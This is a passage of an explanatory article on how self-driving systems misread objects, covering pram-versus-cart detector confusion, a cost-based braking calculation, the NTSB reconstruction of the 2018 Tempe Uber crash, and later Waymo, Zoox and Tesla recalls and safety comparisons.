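The score for prams rises by 2.9 points if mistakes within the pedestrian group are not counted. Ignoring mistakes involving every other class, including all vehicles, adds only another 0.3. By this measure, carts labelled "stroller" account for very little of the shortfall for prams. For children, more than 12 points of the shortfall come from other pedestrians labelled "child".

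Other detectors showed somewhat more confusion across groups. When Ma and colleagues used a different lidar detector, the third level added 1.1 points for prams. In the 2022 study, after camera filtering, it added 4.0 points for TransFusion, which uses both lidar and cameras. Even for TransFusion, most of the missing points had causes other than confusion across groups.

The reverse mistake, labelling a pram as a cart, is more dangerous, but the score is much less informative about it. It excuses false "stroller" detections, but a pram with any other label still counts as missed at all three levels. Such a pram should appear as a false detection in the "pushable-pullable" row, where the third level adds 1.0. Because prams are much rarer than pushable objects, even this small gain could reflect a sizeable share of prams being mislabelled. Suppose a test has 1,000 carts and 100 prams, and the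 detector labels ten of the prams "cart". If these ten detections are spread evenly through the ranking, they lower the AP for carts by only about one point, even though a tenth of the prams have the wrong label.

The confusion matrices in the two studies don't settle this either, because they cover only mistakes within a group. They show that detectors most often confuse a rare class with the most common one in its group, which for prams is adults. Some of this may not be real confusion, because the matrices match detections to any object within two metres, and the person pushing a pram is usually within that distance of it.

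The evidence suggests that detectors have more trouble recognising prams at all than telling them from carts. It doesn't show how many prams detectors label as carts, and the "pushable-pullable" label covers too many other objects to give a figure for carts alone.

Peri and colleagues raise a further objection to their own work. An adult usually pushes the pram, so finding the adult might be enough for safe driving. They reply that a pram can also be unattended. Another reason not to rely on the adult is that the pram enters the road first when somebody pushes it off the kerb.

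### Searching for more examples

If rare classes need more examples, someone has to find them among huge numbers of unlabelled pictures. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences built a test for this task. They combined 423,798 pictures from 11 driving datasets and had people check each one for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. The work took eight months. Thirty of these classes appear in fewer than 250 of the roughly 345,000 training and validation pictures.

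The researchers gave vision-language models a description such as "shopping cart" and had them rank the test pictures by how well each matched it. AP here measures whether pictures that contain the object rank near the top. It doesn't require the models to put a box in the right place, so it isn't comparable with the nuScenes scores.

| Model | Stroller | Shopping cart | Average of all 90 classes |
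|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 30.6 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| NARADIO | 19.0 | 6.7 | 14.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

Seven of the eight models compared found prams more easily than carts, and the eighth, OpenCLIP, did poorly on both. Using five example pictures instead of a description raised the best score for carts only to 9.0. Much of the difficulty comes from the small size of the objects. BLIP2, for example, averaged 13.5 on the largest third of the objects and 1.5 on the smallest third. Half the boxes in the category that includes shopping carts cover less than 28 by 28 pixels.

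GroundingDINO is the best model for finding prams but the least practical, because it has to process every picture again for each new description, which took more than 20 hours for the test set. BLIP2 can process the pictures in advance and then needs about six seconds per search. Training BLIP2 on labelled examples from SearchAD raised its average score from 9.1 to 12.1.

These results do not directly show whether prams are mistaken for carts. But Embacher and colleagues considered such objects easy to mix up, as their labelling instructions show. For the class "wheelchair", they list strollers, shopping carts and wheeled walkers as examples of objects that annotators must exclude.

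### When a car should brake

How much a wrong label matters depends on what the car does with it. Neither nuScenes study connected its detector to a program that plans the car's movements, so neither shows how often these errors would lead to a collision. A simple calculation can at least show which errors matter.

Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a pram. If the car drives on, it risks a cost C_hit with probability p. If it brakes, it pays a cost C_brake for stopping needlessly with probability 1 − p. Braking has the lower expected cost when

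p · C_hit > (1 − p) · C_brake

which is the same as

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

Suppose hitting a pram carries a penalty of 1,000 and a needless stop carries a penalty of 1. (These numbers only illustrate the method, and real ones are much harder to set.) The car should then brake whenever the probability of a pram is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the detector gives an object a probability of 70% for "cart", 25% for "pram" and 5% for "nothing", the top label is "cart", but the expected penalty is 250 for driving on and 0.75 for braking, so the car should brake. It should still brake if the probability of a pram is only 1%.

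In this example, the decision is the same whether the top label is "cart" or "pram". A car should avoid hitting a cart too, which strengthens the case for braking. The label matters more for predicting where an object will move next, a problem that arose in the Tempe collision of 2018.

Right at the 0.1% threshold, however, the car would stop needlessly about 1,000 times for every real pram. Each sudden stop can injure passengers or cause a rear-end crash. If a needless stop does 20 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to 20/1,020, or about 2%.

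Slowing down gently is often a better response to doubt. Suppose it costs 2 units when there is no pram, and reduces the expected cost of meeting a real one from 1,000 to 200. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of a pram | Drive on | Slow down | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 100.0 | 21.8 | 18.0 |

The best choice is to drive on in the first row, slow down in the second and brake in the third. Slowing down also gives the sensors time to collect more data.

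This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 1% of the objects given a 1% probability of being prams really are prams. If a detector gives 0.1% when the true figure is 10%, the car drives on with an expected loss of 100, compared with 18 for braking. Overestimating the probability causes needless stops.

AP does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the detections. Dividing every "stroller" score by ten would leave AP unchanged, but it would turn a score of 10% into 1%. Ma and colleagues adjust their scores in a step they call calibration, but they choose the settings that give the highest AP and state that the step isn't designed to produce accurate probabilities. A car that used these scores with the threshold above would need a separate check of how often detections with each score are correct.

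A detector built for a high AP can also discard information that a cautious driver would want. The combined method deletes every camera detection that has no matching lidar box, since most of these are false. In some of the failures that Ma and colleagues show, it deleted correct camera detections of heavily hidden cars that the lidar detector had missed. If it deleted the detection of a pram in the same way, the car would have no probability to compare with any threshold.

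## The Tempe collision of 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never labelled her a pedestrian. The nuScenes studies cover only the detector's output, while this crash shows what can happen when a car acts on labels that are wrong and keep changing.

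The collision caused the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash and reconstructed it from the driving system's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

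### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

It was just before 10 p.m., and the road was dry and had street lighting. The car was in the right lane, travelling at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

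| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later labels) | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
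| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Only the last of these predictions put her fully in the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, the software had classed Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. She was walking in that direction, so the plan would have taken the car into her path. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her.

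### How each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already located the object. The label supplied a typical goal, so the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

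After a label change, the software had only one position for the object, so it could not calculate a speed or direction and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the next measurement produced the same label, the software had a short history again. But it combined this history with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", and did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were already in the car's path.

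The road's dimensions suggest how much this lost information mattered. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the central median. After 1.7 seconds, with 3.9 seconds left before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 6 metres from the median. She had therefore walked about 3 metres, at roughly 1.8 metres per second. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at that pace she would reach the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before impact. According to the recordings, she was partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact. This rough reconstruction suggests that two earlier positions were enough to predict the danger almost four seconds ahead, however the system labelled her.

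A correct label alone might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalking. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian from one measurement to the next.

Uber knew that people crossed roads in such places. Its training for safety drivers included staged jaywalking, sometimes with motorised dummies, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. The company's test vehicles had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

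### Why the car did not brake in time

Once the software had predicted a collision, other design choices kept it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or required the deceleration to change faster than 5 m/s³. The system then followed these steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over during this time but received no alert.
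2. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could prevent a collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

Uber had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. The pram example involves the same trade-off between needless stops and missed pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system alerted the driver at the start of the delay, but the NTSB timeline puts the alert at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact.

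The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², stopping takes about 27 metres, so the system could not have prevented the collision. Braking instantly at that rate would still have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so deceleration needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left. Even without the delay, the car would probably have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little.

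### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own system that detected pedestrians and cyclists, warned the driver and braked automatically. Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

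Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. So the driver assistance sold with the car might have protected Herzberg better than the experimental system that replaced it.

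Accounts of the crash sometimes confuse the reason for the one-second delay in Uber's software with the reasons Volvo's braking system was off. Fortune (2019) reports that the automated braking system was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar reason. According to the NTSB's final account, the delay was meant to address concern about false alarms. Volvo's system was off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

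### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. She looked up about one second before the impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. During the trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

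Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. According to NHPR, her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a person in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. The car's video makes the road look much darker than it was, and Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact.

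But Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to catch. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee in each car had recorded unusual events. Uber then added this task to the driver's job so that it could put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, and although supervisors rarely watched the recordings, in less than a year they found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

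The NTSB gave these factors different places in its conclusions:

| Factor | Place in the conclusions |
|---|---|
| The driver did not watch the road because of her phone | probable cause |
| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised drivers poorly and did too little to keep them attentive, all because of its safety culture | contributed |
| Herzberg, probably impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | also contributed |
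| Arizona supervised the testing of such vehicles too loosely | also contributed |
| The software could not label her correctly or predict her path | a foreseeable risk that Uber did not manage adequately |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking system without fully replacing it | increased the risk of testing on public roads |

The agency included the software's errors in its findings but did not mention them directly in its statement of probable cause. It reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so the company testing it must provide other safeguards.

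Marc Green, a human factors expert, objects to this ranking. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that a driver who has completed the same route dozens of times without trouble will inevitably become less vigilant, and he finds it inexplicable that the agency treated Uber's role as merely contributing. The NTSB's analysis supports part of this argument, citing research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system and get worse as failures become rarer. Still, fading vigilance alone does not easily explain why the driver streamed a show for the whole trip. The ranking is also not a finding of legal blame, which the agency does not assign.

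### Was the crosswalk a shortcut?

One account of this crash makes it resemble the husky experiment quite closely. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quotes an NTSB document according to which the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk", and IEEE Spectrum describes the limitation in the same way. If this is right, the software used the surroundings to classify a person, much as the husky classifier used snow to classify a dog.

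The NTSB's more detailed documents, its final report and the earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, both state that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But both also describe how the software predicted paths for people it had labelled as pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would be impossible if it never gave them that label. The NTSB's final analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence better because it places the crosswalk restriction in the path prediction rather than in the labelling.

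Even if the labels did depend on crosswalks, this would not prove that the software had learned a shortcut from its training data. Engineers could have written the restriction as a rule, because the system had a detailed map of every road on its route. To test whether the labels depended on crosswalks at all, somebody would have to replay the recordings with a crosswalk added at that spot and see whether the label changed to "pedestrian". Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test when they removed the tag from a horse picture. Neither NTSB document reports such a test.

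Investigators also did not show that any other part of the background misled the software. According to the timeline, the labels after the first came from lidar, which records no colour, so a cue like the whiteness of snow is an unlikely explanation. The software may have confused similar classes, since a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist. Someone walking a bicycle across several lanes may also have been rare in the training data. The NTSB notes only that identifying objects is hard for any such system, so the cause of the changing labels remains unknown.

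The collision also differs from the husky error because, for an image classifier, the wrong label is the whole error. Uber's car had detected an object and repeatedly measured its position, and it should have avoided the object whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. The harm came from software that discarded those positions when the label changed and then relied on an assumed goal for the object that did not fit. More varied training pictures might have made the labels steadier, but keeping the tracking history could have made the car safer even with the same labels.

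### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. The company resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with these changes:

| At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|
| A new label erased the tracking history | The software keeps earlier positions |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal | They may have the goal of crossing the road |
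| Braking waited for one second in an emergency | There is no delay |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | The car brakes hard to soften the impact |
| Deceleration could change by 5 m/s³ | It can change by 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's braking system was off | It stays on |
| One employee in the car, rarely checked | Two employees, and a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
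| Top speed of 72 km/h (45 mph) | Top speed of 40 km/h (25 mph) |

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the actual time of impact, predicted that she would cross and braked early enough to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself on a crash it had studied closely. The new software also labelled her correctly, so the test doesn't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough by itself. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it tested at 40 km/h on a single short loop, which can't show whether the same is true in faster traffic.

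### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, as McCausland reports, and faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also wrote that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert to work out what the driver could have seen.

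Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car, NHPR reports.

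## What vehicles on public roads have misread since 2017

In Tempe, the wrong labels did less harm than the way the software used them. A car can mislabel an object or miss it altogether, sometimes because its software has no class for it. It can also recognise an object but misjudge its distance, or perceive the scene correctly and still make a bad decision. In other incidents, the public evidence doesn't always show which of these happened, because companies seldom release their cars' recordings.

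### Kangaroos and a horse-drawn carriage

While testing its cars in Australia, Volvo found that they misjudged how far away kangaroos were. *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos* (Gilboy, 2017) reports this from earlier coverage by The Guardian and the Australian broadcaster ABC. The cars' system judged an animal's distance by where it seemed to be standing. This had worked in Sweden, where Volvo tested with moose, which stay fairly level with the ground as they move. But when a kangaroo hopped, it seemed to the system to move quickly away from the car and back again.

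Simple geometry explains why. Suppose a camera at height H sees the feet of an animal at distance d, and the software assumes that the feet are on the road. If they are really at height h, the software will calculate

estimated distance = d · H / (H − h)

With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, a kangaroo 30 metres away and 0.7 metres off the ground would seem to be 60 metres away. When it landed, the estimate would drop back to 30. (These numbers are invented, and Volvo's actual calculation was surely more complicated.)

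Recognising the kangaroo would not have fixed this by itself, since the software could still have placed it in the wrong spot. Like a shortcut, the rule worked on the animals used for testing and failed on others. But engineers had apparently chosen this rule, whereas a network learns a shortcut from its training data. Gilboy describes a problem found in testing and mentions no collision.

A Swiss YouTuber filmed a Tesla's display as the car approached a horse-drawn carriage on a road. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 398*, the display showed the carriage as a truck, a car and a person following a car. Software with no class for carriages would probably make errors like these, much as the ImageNet classifier had to call a chinchilla a hamster. But Tesla's software may have had such a class and failed to use it, and we can't tell which from the video.

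It also doesn't show how the car would have behaved. A display shows the driver a simplified scene, perhaps by choosing the closest match from a small set of icons. The program that plans the car's movements may instead use the object's measured position, size and speed, and a car that keeps its distance from a "truck" will also keep its distance from the carriage. But Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, so a flickering icon could be a sign of a serious problem. To find out, someone would have to compare the label changes with the path the car planned at each moment. The database entry describes no collision.

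### What the recall reports cover

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency for vehicle safety, publishes better evidence. When a company finds a safety defect, it must file a report with the number of vehicles, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. A robotaxi company owns its whole fleet, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. These are the main ones since late 2025 from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon:

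| Date of report | Company and problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo, stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, finished 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, final fix still to come |
| 2 July 2026 | Waymo, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, finished 29 June |
| 16 July 2026 | Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | Software update, released 15 July |
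| 19 November 2026 | Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, final fix still to come |
| 19 November 2026 | Waymo, junctions directed by hand | 4,488 | Software update, finished 6 November |

The number of vehicles recalled includes every car running the software, whether or not it went wrong. Zoox, for example, recalled 105 vehicles because of a single event.

### Smoke, floodwater and poor visibility

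That event took place on 20 June 2026 in Las Vegas, Quartz (2026) reports. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had put out traffic cones yet. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it back out, and the first responders blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

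Of all the recalls in the table, this one comes closest to a pure failure of recognition. Zoox said its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. The company described its update as enhancing an existing ability to detect smoke, so the software could probably recognise some smoke but failed on this instance, which may have been unusually thick or oddly placed. Zoox left the report's field for the cause empty. Nothing in the report suggests a shortcut, but a recall report is unlikely to include that kind of detail.

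Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, so smoke looks like a typical long-tail object. But in July, NHTSA published a letter demanding that companies stop their vehicles from interfering with emergencies, and its head rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. Both positions have some merit, because any one car will seldom meet a burning building, but a large fleet in several cities will meet them regularly.

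Waymo's flood recall also involved a car driving into something it should have avoided, but this car had recognised the water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The fault was therefore mainly in the decision to continue. Perception may still have played some part, because judging the depth of water is harder than recognising it, and the car might have stopped if it had estimated the depth correctly.

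The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood. These restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road but don't improve how they handle one. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on forecasting where the floods will be.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, can detect when its cameras' view is poor. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect such conditions, Just Auto reports. NHTSA doubts that this software works well enough. The investigation began on 17 October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, by NHTSA's estimate. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis,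 which covers 3,203,754 vehicles and is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

By then, the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and was examining six more. In several of them, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla judged that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The inquiry has not established a defect so far, and NHTSA was still asking Tesla for more data on 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

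NHTSA (2026) set out to assess whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". A car needs to detect poor visibility as well as other vehicles, because a detector may report nothing either when the road is empty or when fog hides what is on it. Unless another part of the system can tell these cases apart, the car will treat both as an empty road. Adding other sensors helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Zoox's robotaxis have lidar and radar as well as cameras, and one still drove into the smoke.

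### Closed lanes and police officers

The two Waymo recalls of November 2026 affected the most vehicles in the table but have the least to do with recognising objects. The recall concerning junctions followed a collision on 8 May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the collision, based on the company's filing. A police officer directing traffic signalled to a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

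The car had detected the officer, recognized the gesture and followed it. Once the officer was out of sight, it acted as if the order had ended. This resembles the lost tracking history in Tempe. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (May 2025) describes a related problem, warning that a stopped Zoox vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Retaining such information for longer might help in all these cases, but better labels would not.

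The recall over closed lanes is harder to classify because Waymo gave two causes for the problem. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, so this was partly a recognition failure. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Since the cars steered between the cones, they had presumably detected them but did not interpret the row as a lane closure.

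The update that followed was supposed to fix both causes, and the cars returned to freeways on 25 June. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then another three on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. On 10 November, a Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

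In a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one but using common sense and staying behind the police car. Hogan argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules, and that robotaxis struggle when people improvise. This fits the roadblock and the hidden officer well, but it fits the missed signs in Phoenix less well, since those closures had been planned in advance. Waymo has not yet found a final remedy for closed lanes, so conclusions about how much of the problem lies in seeing and how much in deciding could still change.

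The clearest wrong decision led to Waymo's school-bus recall of 2025. Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but sometimes drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the error to a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, the software could determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move. So an improvement in one part of the system caused a fault in another, rather like the repaired classifiers that began to rely on a second shortcut.

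Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated the whole fleet in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the violations it had learned about happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Whether detectors miss some people more often

Researchers have to run a detector on large sets of labelled pictures to learn whether it is slightly worse at finding certain people, because recall reports describe only single events. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested detectors on driving pictures in which they had sorted pedestrians into lighter and darker skin tones. The detectors did roughly five percentage points worse on people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians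 explained the gap. Giving some training examples more weight reduced it.

A larger study by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 pictures and found a bigger gap for children. In the first version of their paper, the detectors found adults about 20 percentage points more often than children, and people with lighter skin about 7.5 points more often than people with darker skin. The difference between men and women was only 1.1 points. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports almost the same figure for children but no longer presents skin tone as a main finding. The result for children is much better supported than the one for skin tone, because the researchers had 20,115 labels for age and only 3,513 for skin tone.

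The nuScenes scores were also much lower for children than for adults, but they exaggerate the danger because a child labelled "adult" counts as missed, even though a car would still detect a person and brake. *Bias Behind the Wheel* counts only children the detector did not detect as pedestrians at all, the error that matters most for safety.

Such studies test research detectors on single camera images, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for robotaxis, which combine several sensors over many frames. Lidar, for instance, doesn't depend on how bright someone's skin looks in a photograph. The gaps may still exist in robotaxis, though, and children are small for every sensor. Robotaxi companies could settle the question by publishing their detection rates by age and skin tone.

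In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Even a car with perfect detection may be unable to avoid a child who runs out from behind an obstacle, so one collision can't establish that children are harder for the car to detect.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

Crashes per mile are a better measure of how dangerous robotaxis are than a list of failures, because human drivers also run into floods, ignore officers and hit pedestrians. Waymo does very well on that measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The American Bazaar (2026) cites an earlier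 claim by the company of 13 times fewer such crashes over 170 million miles, or about 92% fewer.

These figures are consistent because the institute's figure covers crashes in general, including many minor ones that a careful robotaxi can't prevent, such as being hit from behind at a red light.

How safe robotaxis appear depends on which human drivers they are compared with. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, took the human rate from police-reported crashes in the same cities and on the same types of road. They adjusted it for the parts of town where the robotaxis drove most and for unreported injury crashes. Compared with that adjusted rate, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

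Critics want more testing before anyone certifies these gains. Waymo carried out the most favourable studies itself. It also decides where its cars drive and can withdraw them from freeways or flooded districts when they do badly there, while human drivers have to go wherever their trips take them. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it without driving as safely as an alert person. None of these reasons for caution seems large enough to cancel a reduction of this size, especially as the institute's independent figure also shows a reduction.

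These results apply only to Waymo. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more crashes than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

Crash rates also leave out harm that cars cause without crashing. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of alleged incidents in which Waymo's cars entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews. Officials in Austin said the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Bryant Walker Smith, who researches autonomous vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis are replacing one set of transport problems with another.

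Needless braking can also injure people. TechCrunch found that dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox were injured in 2025, often with whiplash from sudden stops, and that the software had frequently braked for debris that wasn't there. Uber had tried to suppress such false alarms with its one-second delay.

### What an average can hide

A low crash rate is strong evidence that a fleet is safe in common situations, but weak evidence that it is safe in rare ones. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in heavy smoke, and a fleet of robotaxis has six over the same distance, five of them in heavy smoke. The fleet has 94% fewer serious crashes overall but five times as many in smoke. Average accuracy on Waterbirds hid failures in the same way.

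The number of miles is also less impressive than it sounds when the object is rare. If a car has met some kind of object n times without a collision, the highest collision probability p that is still reasonably compatible with that record (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. Suppose a fleet meets a person lying in the road once per million miles. In 170 million miles it has 170 such encounters. Even if it has never hit anyone, the true risk could be as high as 3/170, or about 1.8% per encounter. For something it meets once in ten million miles, there are only 17 encounters, and the exact formula allows a risk of 16%.

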